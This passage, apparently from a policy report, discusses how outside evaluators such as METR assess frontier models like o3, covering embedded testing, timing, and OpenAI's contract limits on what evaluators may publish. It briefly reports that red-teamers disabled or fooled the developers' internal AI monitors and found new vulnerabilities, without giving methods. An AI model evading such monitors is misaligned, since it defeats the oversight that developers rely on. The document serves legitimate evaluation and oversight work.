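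METR's tests of the companies' monitoring systems support this approach. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its existing monitors with modest effort. Later in 2026, a METR employee and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Both projects took about as long as METR's work on o3's abilities, but internal access let one or two people test the companies' protections, which the o3 work did not do.

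Periodic assessments would have been less useful for the biggest uncertainty about o3, its biological abilities. METR's proposals deal with loss of control, where internal use can be dangerous. The main danger in biology is misuse by outsiders, who get access to a model when it is released. A company could also release a much more capable model between two assessments. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 between METR's first two exercises, which ran from February to March and from August to October 2026. A company would still have to check whether each new model had abilities that the last assessment did not cover.

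Time is still a question when evaluators work inside a company. The paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists the length and timing of such an assessment among seven design choices that the evaluators and the company should settle before they start.

When time is short, evaluators can still choose their tests well. UK AISI summarises advice from INESIA, France's institute for AI evaluation, to start by working out which results could affect a decision. For o3, that would have meant spending any extra days on biology, where OpenAI thought the model was close to the High threshold. The model was much further from High in AI self-improvement, so another week of testing there would probably not have changed its rating.

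### What evaluators may publish

Evaluators' public notes are the main evidence of how much time and access they had, but OpenAI has some control over what the notes include. In November 2025, it published its principles for outside testing and excerpts from its contracts. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and any publication covered by the main excerpt needs OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI says it reviews these publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

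The contract's broad definition of confidential information includes the agreement's own terms, so an evaluator might need permission even to reveal how much time its contract gave it. The definition also covers outputs from any version of a model that the public can't use. METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3, and under these terms, those results could have stayed confidential after the launch. Another excerpt lets researchers publish results from the released version without this approval. OpenAI published these example excerpts seven months after o3 came out, and METR's terms in April 2025 may have been different.

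OpenAI also offers to pay its evaluators and says that payment never depends on the results. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for this work, although it uses free access and computing credits from AI companies. Refusing payment removes one reason to be lenient with a company, but METR still needs the company's cooperation to test its next model.

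METR acknowledged these limits in its GPT-5.6 Sol report. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a rule that would help, under which companies could remove sensitive details but not hide a finding just because it was unfavourable.

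Criticism in a note that the developer approved is stronger evidence than the absence of criticism. If OpenAI reviewed METR's account of o3, it allowed the remark about "relatively little time" even though it had reason to prefer that METR leave it out. An evaluator that reports no problem with its access may have had plenty of time, or it may have been unable to publish a complaint.
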